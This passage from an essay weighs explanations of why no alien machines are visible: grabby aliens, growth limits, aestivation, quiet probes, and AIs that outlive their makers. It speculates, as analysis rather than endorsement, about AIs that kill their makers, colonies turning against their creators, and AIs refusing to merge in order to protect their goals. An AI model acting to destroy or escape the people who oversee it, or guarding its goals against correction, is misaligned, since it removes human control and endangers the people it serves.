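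Taking it into account raises the first figure to between 53% and 99.6%, and the second to between 39% and 85%, depending on the evidence used. Searches for signals from nearby stars barely change them. A survey of 100,000 galaxies matters more, because it found none where a civilisation was using over 85% of the starlight. The highest figures rely on nobody having settled our part of the galaxy. This evidence only supports those figures if a detectable civilisation would normally settle it, which is the point in dispute.

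In this model, the failure to detect aliens greatly lowers the estimate of how often life begins but hardly affects the estimate of how long civilisations last. This is partly because of the ranges chosen. Sandberg and his co-authors assume that at least one in 100 intelligent civilisations becomes detectable, which leaves out the possibility that nearly all machines stay at home undetected. They acknowledge that their conclusion could change if this fraction were radically uncertain.

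For a simple calculation, suppose there is a 10% chance that something about advanced AI keeps every machine civilisation at home, and that otherwise each one has a 1% chance of expanding. Suppose also that either 1,000 of them could have reached us or none could.

| Chance, before looking, that none could have reached us | Chance, after seeing nothing, that all machines stay at home |
|---|---|
| 0% | 99.96% |
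| 10% | 53% |
| 50% | 18% |
| 90% | 11% |

The absence of visible alien machines counts against expansion, but only weakly unless we have separate evidence that civilisations are common. Someone who was sure that civilisations were common should conclude that machines almost certainly don't expand. But a person who thought it about as likely as not that we are alone should only raise their probability that machines don't expand from 10% to 18%. If astronomers found that life had begun independently on many planets, the absence of visible machines would become much stronger evidence against expansion.

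### Expanders too far away to see

Expanding civilisations could also be common in the universe as a whole but very far apart. In *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021) model "grabby aliens", which are civilisations that spread in every direction at a steady speed, visibly change the territory they take, and keep it unless another such civilisation displaces them.

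The argument starts from the observation that humans seem to have appeared early compared with most advanced life. Advanced life may depend on several hard steps, each of which would usually take much longer than a planet stays habitable. The chance of completing n such steps within a time T is then proportional to Tⁿ. If n is six, a planet that stays habitable ten times as long as another is a million times as likely to produce advanced life. About 95 per cent of stars last longer than the Sun, and some last about 2,000 times as long, so most advanced life should appear in the distant future. Hanson and colleagues calculate that, even if no planet stays habitable for more than 10 billion years, six hard steps would put humans among the earliest 11 per cent of advanced life.

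Grabby aliens would explain why humanity arose early. They would eventually fill the universe, so any civilisation that sees an empty sky must have arisen before that happened.

The model also explains why we might not see the aliens coming. If a civilization started a billion light years away and spread at half the speed of light, then, ignoring the expansion of the universe, its first light would reach us after a billion years and its machines after two billion, so we could watch it approach for a billion years. At 90 per cent of the speed of light, that period shrinks to about 110 million years. In most places, either no aliens would be visible or they would already have taken over, leaving nobody like us there to look.

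The model has only three parameters, which Hanson and his co-authors estimate from evidence:

- The number of hard steps comes from the history of life on Earth. They use six as a middle value and consider three to 12 plausible.
- The rate at which grabby civilisations appear comes from our own date, which they treat as typical of when such civilisations begin. They think this works even if our descendants never expand, just as you could estimate a planet's gravity from how high you felt you could jump, without jumping.
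- The speed of expansion comes from the empty sky. They conclude that it is more than half the speed of light, because we would probably see slower aliens.

On these estimates, grabby civilisations already control 40 to 50 per cent of the universe's volume. Each will eventually hold between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies, and our descendants could meet a grabby civilisation in 200 million to two billion years. There is only about one such civilisation for every million galaxies, so even if p were close to 1, N could be zero in the region we can see.

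The same model limits how many stagnant civilisations there could be, if expanders develop from quiet ones. We could expect even one other civilisation in the whole history of our galaxy only if fewer than about one in 10,000 quiet civilisations ever produced an expander. We could expect one to be active there now only if the fraction were below one in ten million, even assuming that quiet civilisations typically last a million years. Our galaxy could therefore contain many stagnant AIs only if such AIs almost never gave rise to expanders.

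The model can't show that AIs would want to expand, since it includes only civilisations that do. Hanson and his co-authors defend this choice by noting that competing species and cultures on Earth have spread into empty territory, and by arguing that even a few expanders would have an enormous effect. Humanity's early appearance in the universe's history is some evidence that expanders exist, but there could also be another explanation. Planets around small, long-lived stars may be bad places for life, for example because of stellar flares. They reply that this explanation assumes life must develop much as it did on Earth.

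### Growth that collapses or slows down

Perhaps civilisations start to expand but can't sustain it. Haqq-Misra and Baum (2009), in *The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox*, point out that exponential growth on Earth must end, because the planet is finite and receives sunlight at a constant rate. They believe the people of Easter Island used up their resources and their population fell sharply. They also mention the !Kung San of the Kalahari, an intelligent people who have not grown exponentially. They infer that alien civilisations may either grow slowly or grow fast and collapse.

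Slow expansion explains the absence of visible alien machines only if it is extremely slow. A frontier moving at a thousandth of the speed of light would cross the Milky Way in 100 million years. If it still hadn't finished crossing after five billion years, its average speed would have to be less than 6 kilometres a second, about a third of the speed at which the Voyager 1 probe is leaving the Solar System.

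Collapse is also less plausible once a civilisation has spread. The people of Easter Island had nowhere else to go, but a probe that reaches an empty planetary system finds fresh material, and its colony can survive the ruin of the system it came from. Haqq-Misra and Baum accept that the limits to growth may not appear until a civilisation has filled its solar system, or may not exist at all. They also mention that colonisation might spread for a while and then die out because too few colonies go on to establish new ones. If each expanding colony founded five others, but only one in ten of these went on expanding, a civilisation would stop after about ten colonies on average. Dying out this way is less likely for machines that copy their goals accurately, since nearly all the colonies of an AI that wanted to expand would share that goal.

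The researchers Michael Wong and Stuart Bartlett proposed a related "burnout" hypothesis in 2022. They suggest that a civilisation whose growth keeps accelerating needs major innovations at ever shorter intervals to avoid a crisis. If the first innovation delays the crisis by 100 years, the next by 50, the next by 25 and so on, the total delay can never exceed 200 years. A civilisation that foresees this may choose stability instead of growth. Whether it burns out or stabilises, we would see no sign of expansion.

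This is a good reason for an AI not to let its growth accelerate without limit, but the AI could still send out probes and settle new systems while holding its numbers steady in each one. For this to explain why we see no alien machines, some AIs would have to give up that slower growth too, or nearly all of them if there had been many.

### Machines waiting for a colder universe

Machines might also have expanded and then gone dormant. In *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017) call this the aestivation hypothesis, after the summer equivalent of hibernation. Unlike Ćirković's compact civilisations, these machines would first take over a large region of space.

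Their reason for waiting comes from the minimum energy needed to erase a bit, known as Landauer's limit:

E = kT ln 2

where T is the temperature of the surroundings and k is Boltzmann's constant. The radiation left over from the Big Bang is now about 3 degrees above absolute zero, and it cools as the universe expands. In about 1.4 trillion years it will reach a final temperature of roughly 3 × 10⁻³⁰ degrees. A joule of energy saved until then could pay for about 10³⁰ times as many erasures as it can today.

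An AI that wanted as much computation as possible, like the theorem-prover, might therefore gather matter quickly and then do almost nothing for a very long time. Under ordinary discounting, the gain is worth the wait only if the AI discounts the future by less than about one part in 20 billion a year. Sandberg and colleagues reply that a machine could switch itself off for the whole period and experience the wait as an instant.

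The hypothesis also requires that some civilisations matured long before ours, spread over large regions, solved their internal conflicts, and became nearly invisible and able to defend their territory while mostly asleep. But a sleeping civilisation would want to prevent the waste of resources it could use later, and the stars around us are still shining. This objection may not be decisive, since fusion uses up less than one per cent of a star's mass, but an AI that had waited for the sake of efficiency might still care about that loss.

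Charles Bennett, a physicist who helped develop the theory of reversible computing, challenged the central reason for waiting. In *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'* (2019), he, Hanson and Jess Riedel argue that a computer can transfer its disorder to any physical system that isn't already as disordered as it could be, so it doesn't have to heat the cosmic background. Each bit of order in such a system allows one bit to be erased at any time, and waiting for the background to cool doesn't improve that rate. The universe already contains vast amounts of such order, so the machines could start computing now.

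Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković had noted that an ordered supply of something other than energy could be used to erase information, but thought that making one would presumably take work unless it occurred naturally. If Bennett, Hanson and Riedel are right that such supplies are plentiful in nature, the promised 10³⁰-fold gain disappears, along with most of the reason to sleep. Either way, the hypothesis doesn't support the view that AIs lack a wish to expand, because the sleepers it describes have already expanded.

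### Quiet machines, and machines that remain tools

Expanding machines might be hard to notice. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, a speculative paper by an independent researcher who used chatbots to help draft it, predicts small probes, archives and dormant equipment instead of galaxies wrapped in solar collectors. A 10-kilogram probe travelling at one per cent of the speed of light could cross the galaxy in about ten million years. Surveys that look for the waste heat of whole galaxies would miss such a probe, and nobody has searched the Moon or the asteroids thoroughly for small artefacts.

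The paper argues that at least some old civilisations would have sent such probes as insurance. It takes the lack of any known artefact as a sign that no civilisation with self-sustaining space industry arose near enough to reach us, rather than concluding that probes are probably here. The paper doesn't consider the danger that a colony might turn against its maker. That danger could deter many AIs from sending one, but it would undermine the conclusion only if it deterred nearly all of them.

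De Visscher (2020), in *Artificial versus Biological Intelligence in the Cosmos*, thinks quiet machines may already be around us. He ran the Drake equation many times with uncertain factors, for both biological and artificial civilisations. In his main version, machines dominate the Milky Way in 48% of runs, living beings in 16% and neither in 36%. However, he counts machines as dominant whenever both are present, because he assumes they would spread much faster. He suggests the machines are spread thinly, use resources efficiently and have no interest in us, so their signals never reach us.

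However efficient a machine is, the energy it takes from a star must eventually leave as heat, so machines that captured most of a galaxy's starlight would glow in the infrared. They could stay hidden only if they left most of the light unused, which would suit an AI with modest goals but not the theorem-prover. De Visscher expects machines to merge when they meet, so that none could act differently from the rest and become conspicuous. But an AI with reason to protect its goals might well refuse to merge with one that had different goals.

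A second speculative paper, *Observations concerning the extinction of humanity and exocivilizations* (Dougan, 2026), argues that machines would not become independent. Dougan claims that intelligent species tend to die out because they have too few children. He forecasts that if human fertility settles at 1.35 children per woman, about ten million people will be left by around 2550. He argues that the machines of such species haven't colonised the galaxy because machines never become conscious, remain tools, and stop working when nobody needs them.

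Dougan treats the empty sky as evidence about consciousness, but the sky would look the same if no other species had ever built machines. A machine also doesn't need to be conscious to copy itself, any more than a bacterium does. Dougan is right that many tools would stop once nobody gave them instructions, but his explanation works only if every species left behind only tools of that kind, even after centuries of using machines to replace missing workers.

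### If AIs destroy their makers

The astronomer Michael Garrett proposed that AI may end or destabilise civilisations before they can settle more than one planet, according to *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*. This could explain why we see no living aliens, but it doesn't explain the absence of alien machines as easily, because an AI that has destroyed its makers is still there and might expand. If 900 civilisations had ended this way, and each AI independently had a 1% chance of expanding, the chance that none expanded would be about 0.01%.

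The explanation works better if the AI dies too. An AI that killed its makers before it was self-sufficient would soon break down, and so would machines that had fought a war with each other. Such failures are more believable than every surviving AI happening to want quiet, but if there had been many civilisations, these failures would also have to happen in almost all of them.

But the AIs wouldn't all need the same reason for not expanding. Suppose 90% of them had goals they could satisfy with one star, 90% of the rest were too afraid of what their colonies might become, and 90% of those left broke down early. Only one in 1,000 would expand, so with 1,000 such AIs there would be a 37% chance that none did.
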